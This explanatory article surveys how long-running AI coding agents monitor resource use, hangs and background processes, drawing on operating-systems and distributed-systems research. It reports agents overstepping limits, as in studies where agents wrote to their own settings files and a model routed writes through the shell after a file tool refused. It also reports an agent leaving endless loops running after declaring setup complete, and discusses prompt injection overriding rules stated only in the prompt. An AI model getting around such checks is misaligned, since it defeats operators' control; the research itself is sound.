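# Self-monitoring of resource use and liveness in long-running software agents

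## How a long-running software agent works and how it fails

A software agent is a language model that works inside an ordinary program, which runs commands, edits files and calls other services on the model's behalf. Engineers call this program the harness, or scaffolding. The two terms are usually interchangeable, though Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, uses "scaffolding" only for the code that assembles the agent before the first prompt. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first prompt to the end of the session.

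During a run, an agent may start builds, test suites, web servers and training jobs, some of which go on for hours. It also uses memory, time, money and tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. A person watching the run can notice when a process has stopped working or the agent is using too much of a resource. If nobody is watching, the model can choose to read a clock or list its processes (self-monitoring), and other software can impose limits regardless of what the model does (outside enforcement). Operators of distributed systems, in which many machines work together with nobody watching each one, have faced this problem for decades and developed most of the standard remedies.

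Most agent work is still short. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work by the coding agent Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Those sessions were interactive, and unattended runs can last much longer. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an 85.5-hour run of experiments on training a small language model and a seven-day run in the factory-building game Factorio. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes agents that built a first-person shooter over several days and more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents worked for 11 days on a computer-checked proof, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher.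 These unattended runs were showcases by people who build agents, so they show what is feasible but may not be typical.

### One cycle of work

A model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the shell and a command to run. The harness reads the request, starts a process, collects the output, appends it to the conversation as text and sends the conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

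Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe an example in which a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a type error in a Python file. In the first cycle, the model requests the file's contents and the harness returns them. In the second, the model finds the error on line 42 and requests a patch. In the third, it requests a run of the test suite, and the output is so long that the harness has to shorten the conversation before it can call the model again. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) gives complete code for this kind of loop in only 18 lines, including a limit on the number of cycles.

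The model ends its turn by replying without a tool call. A single turn can contain hundreds of calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness can also end the work. The one in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) stops after a fixed number of model cycles or after 30 minutes. Bui's harness, OpenDev, stops after the model fails to recover from a series of errors. It also checks the agent's task list for unfinished items before accepting that a task is complete.

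Processes that an agent starts can keep running after its turn ends. A shell command can launch a training job in the background and return immediately. The harness passes any output from the command back to the model, and the job keeps running. Unless the harness reports on the job, the model gets no further information about it until it checks, for example by reading a log file. If the program that started the job exits or stops tracking it, the job becomes an orphaned process, and agents do lose processes this way.

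### What reaches the model

The model does not run between calls. Karten and colleagues write that its next decision can draw only on its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its active context, the text in the current call. If a test suite takes three hours, its output reaches the model as the next piece of text, just as it would after three seconds. If the harness waits for the suite to finish before calling the model again, the model cannot detect a problem during those hours. Self-monitoring therefore works only at the boundaries between cycles, and if a command never returns, the harness, the operating system or a person has to end the wait.

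The model also has no clock while it is writing. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which may take 4 seconds to generate on a data-center processor, 20 on a consumer one or 8 over a network connection. Nothing in the text distinguishes these cases, so the model can learn the time only from additional text. The harness can add it, as in one experiment in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), where each user message included a note of how many minutes had passed. The model can also call a clock tool. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) had users return to a conversation after a gap. When the user's message gave no date, four reasoning models called the clock in 157 of 168 cases, while a fifth model called it in 1 of 42. Some models therefore do check the time, but a resumed conversation is an easier cue than an hour passing in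 the middle of a task.

The model's context window also limits the conversation's length. The window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, input and output together. For Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, it is a million. Because the harness resends the conversation with every call, a long run eventually fills the window, and the model's reasoning tends to get worse before then. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness asks a model to summarize the history and continues from the summary. OpenDev first tries methods that take less compute, such as hiding old tool output once the window is 80% full, and writes a full summary only at 99%. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found one agent, Cline, that leaves the decision to compact to the model, and one, Gemini CLI, that checks its own summaries.

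Whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model, even if the harness keeps the full transcript on disk. Each later summary builds on the earlier ones, so losses can accumulate. In the Codex example, the agent might lose the details of the failed tests, its decision about the fix, or the user's original request. Tirmazi and colleagues measured the loss in an extreme case. They put 15,000 items into a conversation, told Anthropic's compaction service that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given item had been on the list, and then asked about items. The answers were close to random guesses and far worse than those of a Bloom filter (a compact data structure for such queries) of the same size. No agent has 15,000 processes to remember, so this test overstates the danger for an ordinary run. But process numbers and start times are also arbitrary details, and a summary can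 read well without them.

Developers often respond by keeping the record outside the conversation. In the Fermat project, the first teams of agents soon lost track of the project's state. The project succeeded after the researchers moved to a platform that maintained a graph of the theorems and their dependencies. Anthropic's *Long running Claude*, a guide to multi-day scientific computing, recommends a progress file.

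### An overnight run and four ways it can fail

A user might tell an agent to train a small neural network and test it by morning, then leave for the evening. The agent has 8 hours, 50 dollars and 16 GB of memory. It has to prepare the data, start the training job in the background, wait for it to finish, run the tests and write up the result.

An agent can spend a $50 allowance within hours. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and it writes about 65 tokens a second, according to Tirmazi and colleagues. The allowance therefore buys a million output tokens, which the model could write in a little over four hours, with nothing left for input. Input adds up because every call resends the conversation. Once the conversation has reached 100,000 tokens, each call costs a dollar at full price, so an agent that checked the training log once a minute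 would spend the whole allowance in 50 minutes. Caching, a discount on text that the provider has recently processed, lowers the bill, but frequent monitoring can still use up the allowance.

The training job may crash, meaning its process exits before the work is done. For example, the operating system might kill it for trying to use more than 16 GB of memory. A crash usually leaves evidence, such as an exit code or an error message. The harness can return this evidence to the model immediately if the command ran in the foreground, but evidence from a background job may stay in a log file until the agent opens it. If the agent waits six hours to do so, it loses most of the night.

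A hung process waits for something that never comes, such as data from a stalled download, the release of a lock held by another process, or a password that nobody is there to type. It still appears in the list of running processes, but its log stops growing. A healthy job that is loading a large dataset can look the same.

An agent can also keep running without making progress. The model responds to every call, commands return, and files change, but the network's test accuracy doesn't improve because the agent keeps making and undoing the same edit. This is hard to judge from outside because real progress can be uneven. In the seven-day Factorio run, the agent completed 24 of the game's 196 technologies in bursts, with long periods of construction between them. An observer could have mistaken those periods for stalls and stopped the agent while it was still making progress.

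Runaway consumption is the use of tokens, money, memory or processor time far beyond what the task justifies. It can happen while the agent is making progress, for instance if it starts 40 training jobs when two would be enough. It can also result from the other failures. For example, an agent that restarts a crashed job 50 times without changing anything makes no progress and also wastes money.

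Users catch some of these problems when they watch their agents, but nobody is there to interrupt an agent overnight. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, and Claude attributed 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or excessive. This figure is only a rough guide to how often such problems occur, because the category is broad and a model did the classification.

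### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide the requirements on a program into safety and liveness properties, which helps explain why a hang is harder to catch than an overspend. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made precise this distinction, which Leslie Lamport had drawn in 1977. A safety property states that some bad thing never happens. If an execution violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing the program does afterward can undo it. "The agent never spends more than 50 dollars" is a safety property in this sense, which is much narrower than the one in "AI safety".

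A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the training job finishes". However long the job has been silent, it may still finish. Formally, every finite beginning of an execution must have some continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite period of observation can show a violation.

An agent needs both safety and liveness properties. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. An agent that stopped after its first cycle would stay well within its limits of 50 dollars and 16 GB, but it would not have trained the network by morning. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a program's executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is total correctness, which combines the safety property that the program never ends with a wrong result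 and the liveness property that it ends.

By definition, adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. The requirement that a job finish has no moment at which it is violated, but a simple timer can detect when a job has failed to finish within eight hours. The timer will sometimes report a failure when the job needed only one more minute. Some hangs do begin at an identifiable moment. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, and a monitor that tracks which processes are waiting for which others can detect a deadlock when it forms. When a job is waiting for a response from a remote server, there is no such sign, and a time limit is usually the best method available.

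### Four mechanisms and three places to put them

A heartbeat is a signal that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If a machine crashes without being able to report it, as when it loses power, other machines can infer the crash from the missing signals. Agent developers also use "heartbeat" to mean a timer that wakes the agent on a schedule, as in Karten and colleagues' harness.

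A timeout is a time limit after which the waiting party stops waiting and may also stop the work. It prevents a lost reply or a hang from causing an endless wait.

A quota is an enforced upper limit on a resource such as tokens, money, calls or memory. Quotas guard against runaway consumption, which was first a problem on shared computers, where one user's program could fill the disk or take the processor away from everybody else.

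A circuit breaker blocks calls to a service after repeated failures and later lets a test call through to check whether the service has recovered. It is meant to prevent the cascade of failures that starts when many programs keep retrying an overloaded service, which ties up their own resources and keeps the service from recovering.

Heartbeats, timeouts and quotas don't measure progress directly. An agent that makes and undoes the same edit all night can send every heartbeat on time, finish each command before its timeout and stay within its quotas until the money runs out.

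A safeguard can be part of the model's behavior, the harness, the operating system, or the provider's service. In the overnight run, the model might decide to set a time limit on the training command and check the log every half hour, if the job's details are still in its context. The harness can count cycles and costs after every call without any decision by the model. OpenDev does this for costs. It also starts commands in separate process groups, so that one kill signal reaches a command and any processes it started. The operating system can limit the job to 16 GB, and the provider can reject calls once the account has spent 50 dollars, even if the harness has crashed. Where each safeguard belongs is debatable, because the outer layers can force a job to stop but often lack the information to tell a stuck job from a slow one.

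## Choosing between the model's own behavior and outside enforcement

The model usually has more information about the task than the outer layers do, but its behavior is not guaranteed. Designers of operating systems and networks argued over similar trade-offs decades before language models existed, and many of their conclusions apply to agents.

### Why a safeguard may need to be outside the model

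A model cannot report its own stall because it writes nothing while the harness waits for a command or for the provider, so an instruction such as "tell the user if you get stuck" has no effect then. Engineers of embedded devices such as space probes handle this problem with a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that working software keeps restarting. If the software hangs, the counter runs down to zero and resets the processor. A program in a bad state may still restart the counter on schedule, so *Comprehensive and Efficient Runtime Checking in System Software through Watchdogs* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2019) recommends that the program first check its own condition, including its resource use.

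Outside enforcement also protects a limit from the agent it restricts. If the agent in the overnight run has an eight-hour deadline stored in a file it can edit, the deadline holds only while the agent leaves that file alone. In tests reported in *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three widely used coding agents all wrote to their own settings files, though the tests did not establish whether the changes took effect.

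The classic criteria for a control that holds regardless of what the controlled program does come from a report for the US Air Force, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the report assumed that one of them might write programs to take control of it. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

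- The system must always invoke it, with no path around it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the time failed. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system often worked on the program's behalf with that check suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the enforcement mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

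Li and colleagues apply these criteria to agents and conclude that a rule stated only in the prompt, such as "never spend more than 50 dollars", meets none of them. No code compares the bill with the rule before each call, so the model can fail to follow it. The rule is in the same input as web pages and tool results, and text in those can override it. Nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will respond to the rule in every context. Li and colleagues judge that a sandbox that confines the whole agent meets all three criteria, and that hooks, which are pieces of code that intercept tool calls, meet the first two and partly meet the third.

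Anderson was defending against a malicious user, however, whereas an agent that overspends has usually made a mistake. A one-sentence prompt rule that the model follows 99 times in 100 prevents most overspending. The rule fails Anderson's criteria because it offers no guarantee, and the lack of a guarantee matters most when a single violation would be serious.

### How many protections agents have

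Li and colleagues also tried to count the operating-system protections that agents lack. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks, such as process identifiers, file permissions and clocks, and looked for a counterpart to each in the research literature and in the documentation and available source code of five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Because they started from textbooks rather than known attacks, they could record mechanisms that agents lack entirely.

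According to the paper, only 11 of the 116 operating-system mechanisms have an equivalent in agents, and 65 have no counterpart. Another 26 have a counterpart whose protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that the agent can get around. The remaining 14 work so differently in agents that the usual reasoning about them no longer applies. All 6 mechanisms for resource accounting are missing. The paper reports no limits on how much memory an agent's tasks take, how many files they open, how deeply sub-agents can start further sub-agents, or how many tokens the agent uses. Agents also lack an equivalent of the operating system's watchdog, so hangs go undetected.

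These counts are less certain than they look, because the verdicts for 84 of the 116 mechanisms rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design, without a test or a published measurement. "Missing" means that they found no counterpart, and they note that one counterexample in code would change a verdict. Some harnesses have limits of this kind, such as the 30-minute cutoff in *Code Isn't Memory*. The finding about resource accounting is therefore better evidence about a few major products than about agents in general.

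Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched the analysis for 16 and led to a more precise description for 7. For the other 2, the experiments found a weak counterpart where the analysis had found none. If the 84 untested verdicts changed at the same rate, about half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not choose the tested mechanisms at random.

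### What the model knows and the outer layers do not

In the overnight run, the training job might write nothing to its log for forty minutes. This is normal if the script reports only after each full pass through a large dataset, but something is probably wrong if it usually prints a line every ten seconds. The model started the job and may have written the script, so its context can show which case applies unless compaction has removed the details.

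Operating systems lack this knowledge by design. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that the concept of a process includes no goal and no value of continuing. Limits on a process come from outside, and its termination is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". An operating system can enforce an eight-hour limit, but it cannot determine whether a ninth hour would be worth the money.

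*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the general argument for leaving such judgments to the application. If only the application has the knowledge needed to perform a function completely and correctly, the layers beneath it cannot fully provide that function, although a partial version may improve performance. The paper's main example is copying a file between computers. The disk may return wrong data, a program may corrupt the data while moving it through memory, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these threats. To be sure the copy is correct, the application has to read it back from the second disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's checksum. The network's reliability then affects only how often the application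 has to retry.

Programmers at MIT learned this from a network that checked data on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined its parts. They assumed these checks made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data while a gateway was storing it. One gateway developed a fault and swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to correct the files by comparing them with old listings.

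Saltzer and colleagues make a similar point about delivery receipts. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the other computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving application could confirm that. Similarly, a heartbeat from a training job confirms that the process is running, but the user wants a network that classifies images correctly, and checking that requires testing the network.

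*End-to-end arguments in system design* states several limits to its own argument. Lower layers can save a lot of work by resending lost messages along the way. If a network loses one message in a hundred and doesn't resend it, a file of 100 messages arrives intact only about 37% of the time, and a file of 500 messages less than 1% of the time. The argument also does not cover cases where the application is the threat. A network may need to encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from leaking information, even if well-behaved programs already encrypt their own. A cap on an agent's spending similarly guards against a misbehaving agent. *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, by Moors, accordingly treats trust as an important criterion for where to put a function.

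It can also be unclear where the "end" is. The model is closer to the goal than the operating system is, but the goal belongs to the user. The model can mark a task finished when it is not, so the last check may have to come from a person or from a test the model did not write.

### Gray failures and built-in watchdogs

Outside detectors have trouble with programs that are only partly broken. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) discusses gray failures, in which a component is neither fully working nor clearly down and the symptoms are subtle. Its main example is ZooKeeper, which other programs use to coordinate their work. In one company's cluster, the lead server kept exchanging heartbeats with the other servers while clients could not write data. The heartbeat detectors missed the failure, but the programs that depended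 on ZooKeeper ran into it at once because their requests timed out.

Huang and colleagues built Panorama, a tool that inserts code into programs so that each program reports the errors it encounters when it calls another. Panorama detected all 15 gray failures the team reproduced, each in under 7 seconds. Existing detectors caught only one of them within five minutes.

An agent's model is well placed to make such reports because it sends requests to the servers it has started and reads the logs of its jobs. But Huang and colleagues also found that programs tend to handle errors without reporting them, for instance by retrying or using an old result. A model can hide a problem from the user in the same way if it works around a failing server without mentioning it.

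Lou and colleagues propose putting the detector inside the program. Their watchdog runs in the same process as the main program and regularly performs small versions of its real operations, such as writing a record to disk. If disk writes hang, the watchdog's test write hangs too. A separate part of the watchdog, which the hang does not affect, detects that the test has not returned and raises an alarm. Lou and colleagues recommend keeping outside detectors as well, because the watchdog can also stop working if the whole process becomes unresponsive.

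The same team measured the benefit of automatically generated watchdogs in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020). They studied 100 partial failures in five widely used server programs. In 48 of them, some function was stuck although the process could still answer heartbeats. They then reproduced 22 failures in six programs and compared the watchdogs with four other kinds of detector. The watchdogs caught 20 failures, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds, and the best other detector caught 11.

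The watchdogs had the advantage of exercising the program's own operations with its current data. Running inside the program does not by itself explain their result, because one of the weaker detectors also ran there, calling internal functions with made-up requests, and it caught only 3 failures. The watchdogs reduced the programs' throughput by 5% to 7% and were poor at catching silent errors, such as wrong results, which made up 15 of the 100 failures in the first study. The best of the other detectors, a script that scanned logs and performance figures, caught both of the failures that the watchdogs missed, although in one program up to 9.6% of its checks raised false alarms. Lou and colleagues built the competing detectors themselves, so it is uncertain how much better the watchdogs are, but the results favor using both kinds of detector.

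Whether an agent's model monitors a process from inside or outside depends on the process. The model is outside a background training job, so it can keep working when the job hangs, and it can also use detailed information about the job. It can't monitor its own stalls and mistakes with the same independence.

### Tests of both approaches

The experiments by Li and colleagues help separate the model's contribution from the harness's. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued a fixed series of tool calls, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose the actions. If the script causes damage and the real model does not, the protection comes from the model's behavior.

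One experiment tested what happens when a file changes after an agent reads it but before the agent writes its own version, which can erase the change. In the scripted runs, Claude Code's file-writing tool rejected such a write because the file had changed. The file-writing tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI allowed it, as did the shell in all three products. Yet the real model kept the other edit in 99 of 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by adding its text to the end. Most of these setups had no enforced check that would have saved the edit, so its survival depended on the model's behavior.

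This is good evidence that self-monitoring can work, but it doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary. Even if the runs were independent, 99 successes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. All the runs used the same model and started in fresh containers, so they are weak evidence about the tenth hour of a session. By then, compaction may have removed any record of when the agent last read the file.

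The same model can also behave differently in different harnesses. When a task gave it a reason to contact an internal network address, it did so in five of five runs in Codex CLI, one of five in Gemini CLI and none of five in Claude Code. Li and colleagues suspect that differences in the system prompts and available tools are responsible, though they did not test these separately. A developer who relies on a model's good behavior may therefore have to retest it after changing the harness.

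Outside checks failed too, mostly because they covered too little. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project's folder, but the shell had no such restriction. In all five runs with the real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. This breaks Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check. The model could bypass the check without hostile intent, because the shell was another way to finish the task. A time limit that applied only to foreground commands would have the same weakness. An outside control can also misreport its result, as when a command to stop a task reports success but the process keeps running.

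Some harnesses try to combine outside enforcement with a model's understanding by having a second model approve each action. Li and colleagues sent broken or empty replies to two such monitors, in Claude Code and Codex CLI, and both blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. Blocking by default is the safe choice, but in an unattended run a faulty monitor can then halt the agent. Both monitors also read text the agent had written, so the agent could in principle influence them. The experiments did not test whether such text could lead them to approve a harmful action.

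### Three questions to ask of any safeguard

A developer deciding where to put a safeguard can ask who has the information, who shares the fault, and what a miss costs.

The information needed for monitoring is often split between layers. The provider has the billing data, the operating system measures how much memory a job is using, the harness tracks how long a command has been running, and the model has the context for what the command is meant to do. Sometimes one layer can pass another the information it needs. For example, when the model starts a training job, it can send the harness the maximum expected gap between log entries, such as forty minutes. The harness can then watch for a longer gap without any information about what the job does.

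The problem that a safeguard should catch can also disable the safeguard. For example, a model that is waiting for a hung command cannot time that command. A model that has misunderstood the task will probably also misjudge its own progress, because it measures progress against the wrong goal. Exposing a check to the same fault can help with detection, as in the test writes of a built-in watchdog, provided that something unaffected by the fault raises the alarm.

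How reliable a safeguard needs to be depends on how much harm a miss would do. If the agent overwrites an edit that version control has saved, someone loses a few minutes, and a model that prevents this 97% of the time may be good enough. Nobody can recover $5,000 already spent on tokens, so a hard cap makes sense even if the layer that enforces it has no information about the task. False alarms also matter, because a timer that kills a healthy training job in its seventh hour can waste as much of the night as an unnoticed hang.

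## How agents lose track of background processes

Information about the training job in the overnight run exists in three places. The operating system has a table of running processes, the harness has a list of the tasks it started, and the model's context contains whatever text the harness has returned about the job. An agent has lost track of a job when these no longer match, for instance when the job has exited but the context still describes it as running.

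The harness is at fault if its list of background processes is wrong or if it ends a job by accident. The model is at fault if it acts against correct information in its context. The interface between them is at fault if the text that reaches the model omits something the harness or the operating system could have supplied. Better models will fix only some of these failures, because a model can't act on a status it never receives.

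### Stopping a job by its task number

Every process has an ID and a parent, the process that started it. When a model runs a command in the background, the harness usually starts a shell, and the shell starts the command. If the harness records the shell's ID, stopping the task may end only the shell. The command then keeps running as an orphaned process, and on Linux its new parent is usually init, the system's first process.

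In one of their thirteen experiments, Li and colleagues tested how three coding agents stop background tasks. A script tried to stop a task with each product's own tools, five times per product, and the researchers inspected the container afterward. No model was involved, so any failure would come from the harness.

Only Codex CLI (version 0.160.0) stopped the task, by sending Ctrl-C to the terminal session it was running in. Claude Code (2.1.289) returned a success message and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running under init. Gemini CLI (0.62.0) could list background processes but had no tool to stop them, and the numbers in its list belonged to wrapper shells. Each product gave the same result in all five runs.

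Claude Code's false success message is worse than an error message, because the model could try again after an error. Once the false success is reported, the task is gone from the harness's list, and the remaining evidence is in the operating system's process table, which the model has no particular reason to read. Suppose the agent in the overnight run stops its training job to restart it with a different setting. If the old job survives, two jobs compete for the same 16 GB of memory, and the operating system may kill the new one. The agent might then spend an hour looking for a bug in the new setting.

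According to the appendix to the same paper, Claude Code and Gemini CLI leave orphaned background processes behind, while Codex CLI reaps them, meaning it collects their exit status and clears them away. Li and colleagues still class this kind of cleanup as missing from agents in general. Their results apply to single versions of products that change often, and they have notified the vendors, so the false success message may not last.

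Software that supervises agents from outside can fail in the same way. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a supervisor for 16 agents that were running molecular simulations. At first, the supervisor's signals reached the agents but not their simulations, because the simulation program's process manager ran in its own session. The developers found this defect only when they ran real agents, as no scripted job had exposed it. The supervisor now signals the whole process tree under each agent.

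An agent can also stop processes by accident. Commands such as `pkill` end every process whose name or command line matches a pattern, and a loose pattern can match more than the intended job, possibly even the agent's own session. This would be a model error, since the model chooses the command, although a harness could protect its own process from the commands it runs.

Li and colleagues had a related problem with their own measurements. Picking the newest process as the target could select one of the agent's own commands instead. They recommend putting a unique marker in the target's command line, and an agent could mark its training job the same way.

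### Jobs that end or survive without notice

A harness can end a job that nobody asked it to stop. For *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a small test program that logs its start, any signals it receives, its normal end and a heartbeat every two seconds. They started it in several ways on Windows, from Claude Code 2.1.286 and from Codex CLI 0.153.4, which ran in headless mode (without its interactive interface). The log recorded what happened to the program, regardless of what the harness or the model reported.

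| Started from | Method | What happened to the program | What the agent received or answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, main agent | The harness's background mode | Ran to the end | Received a notice |
| Claude Code, main agent | Foreground, past the time limit | Moved to the background and ran to the end | Received a notice |
| Claude Code, main agent | Background through the shell | Ran to the end | Received no notice |
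| Claude Code, sub-agent | The harness's background mode | Died after 2 to 6 of 150 seconds | Received no notice |
| Codex CLI | Foreground | Died after 10 to 14 of 100 seconds | Answered "still running" |
| Codex CLI | PowerShell's `Start-Job` | Never started | Answered "unknown" |
| Codex CLI | PowerShell's `Start-Process` | Outlived the session and ran to the end | Answered "unknown" |
| Codex CLI | `nohup` or `start /b` | Outlived the session and ran to the end | Answered "still running" |

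A sub-agent is a second agent that the main one starts for part of the work. When a sub-agent started a program using Claude Code's own background mode, the program died as soon as the sub-agent returned. The same program survived when the sub-agent launched it through the shell. So if the main agent told a sub-agent to start a training job and report back, reporting back could kill the job. The fault lies with both the harness, which ended the program, and the interface, which gave no notice that it had ended. Without that notice, even a careful model would assume the job was still running.

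Codex CLI's agent gave a wrong answer about the foreground program, which had died long before its planned end. In a separate test on Linux, Yang and colleagues found that Codex CLI's shell tool returns after ten seconds even if the command has not finished. If the Windows version works the same way, the last information the model received was that the program was running. The two answers of "unknown" were more accurate, because the model could not tell from the text it had received.

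Harnesses also handle slow foreground commands differently. On Linux, Claude Code moves a command to the background after 120 seconds. The research harness mini-SWE-agent kills it after 30 seconds, and Goose, another coding agent, sets no limit. The command alone gives no indication of which will happen, so a way of running commands that works in one harness can lose a job in another.

### Processes with no end condition

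Some background processes keep running because the model never gave them a stopping condition. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and shell access, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. In the fourth case study, the researchers tried to get agents into endless loops.

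Researchers first told an agent called Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, at growing intervals, and stopped. The researchers then told Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file for signs that it had gone stale. Ash started two shell scripts that looped forever, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and answered "Setup Complete!" When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version for more files.

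Most of the fault lies with the model. It wrote the loops, and its answer shows that it could work out the consequences when asked. The second request contributed because, unlike the first, it had no stopping condition, and the researchers had designed it so that every check would change the file. The setup placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, so nothing outside the model ended the scripts. One agent on one model (Kimi K2.5) is enough to show that this can happen, as the researchers intended, but not to estimate how often it does.

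The same problem appeared in ordinary use when an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The instruction had no end condition, so the agent kept replying to emails it had already answered. The owner had to refine the instruction over several days and finally limited replies to unread emails.

Two versions of the study give conflicting accounts of another loop. A researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. According to the paper version, the exchange went on for at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens at the time of writing. According to the web version by Shapira and colleagues, it lasted about an hour on February 8, until the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that drove it.

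The web version is probably the later one, and its figure of an hour is more credible. It links to the raw logs, and its timeline of the study runs to February 22. If the nine days began on February 8, the sentence about them dates from about February 17. The token count also fits an hour better, because 60,000 tokens over nine days is less than 7,000 a day, which is low for two agents in constant conversation. The web page has no date or list of changes to confirm the order.

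The two figures lead to opposite conclusions about self-monitoring. In the nine-day account, the loop ran until the owner stepped in, while in the one-hour account the agents ended it themselves. The second account is only partly reassuring, because Flux had also set up a job to poll for Ash's messages indefinitely, and it is unclear whether the agents stopped that job too.

People misjudge loops too. Before these tests, the agents' owner shut Flux down because two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

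### Acting before a result arrives

A model can act as if a job has finished while the job is still running normally. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle several tasks when tool results are late. Each of the 712 test cases combines two or three unrelated tasks, each requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls. After a call, the environment returns a message that the result is not available yet. The model can work on another task while it waits and return to the first when the result arrives. A case counts as solved only if the model makes the right calls in every task and leaves the simulated environment in the right state.

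The best of 19 models, GPT-4.1, solved 38.06% of the cases. The score is low because of both the strict scoring and the delays. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks, and if its successes were independent, it would finish both tasks of a pair 45% of the time and all three of a triple 30% of the time. The delays also lowered scores, since models did better when they received results immediately.

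Shi and colleagues describe three failures that have to do with keeping track of tasks:

- Weaker models often made the next call in a task before the result of the previous one had arrived. Some invented the missing value from what they assumed the result would be.
- Some models worked on the most recent task and neglected earlier ones. This was more common with three tasks than with two and almost absent in models with around 70 billion parameters.
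- Some confused the tools of different tasks, for example by calling a flight-booking tool in the middle of a data-processing task. They rarely recovered after such a mistake.

These faults lie in the model, since the environment's output clearly showed that the result was pending. In the overnight run, an agent might test the network before training had finished. If a file from a previous training job was still on the disk, the test would return a plausible accuracy for the wrong network, and nothing in the output would show the mistake.

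*AsyncTool* tested models that are now old, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and none is newer than 2025. The larger models almost never neglected tasks, which suggests that current models do better. But general ability may not reliably predict performance, because GPT-5 scored 31.32%, below the older GPT-4.1.

A newer benchmark, *AOS-Bench* (2026), also points to coordination as the weakness. It gives each agent system the same tasks first one by one and then as a stream that arrives over time in a shared environment. Systems failed to solve a task in at most one scored trial each, so most of the undelivered work came from poor management of the stream. Under the heaviest workload, a policy of handling one task at a time left 73% of the tasks unclaimed, while the systems' own methods took up about three quarters of them. In a case study with thirty tasks, identical repeats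 of the same test produced the full range of outcomes for one system, so a single good run is a poor predictor of the next. Because the benchmark tests whole systems, it does not show how much the model and the harness each contributed to these failures.

### A false status

Sometimes the model waits correctly but the harness gives it the wrong status. In a post titled *Bug* on Google's AI developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes commands that finish in the terminal while the agent's status tool keeps returning "RUNNING" and no output. The problem had no predictable trigger, but once the tool lost track of a command, it never recovered. The agent then polled for 5 to 10 minutes or more, several times in a session, until the user canceled and pasted in the output. The list of running commands also filled with commands that had finished long before but were marked as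 running for over six hours.

This is a single user's account, but if it is accurate, the fault is clearly in the harness. A second tool that reads the terminal also returned nothing for the lost commands. After a few identical answers, the model could still have limited the waste by looking for the command's output files or checking the process table.

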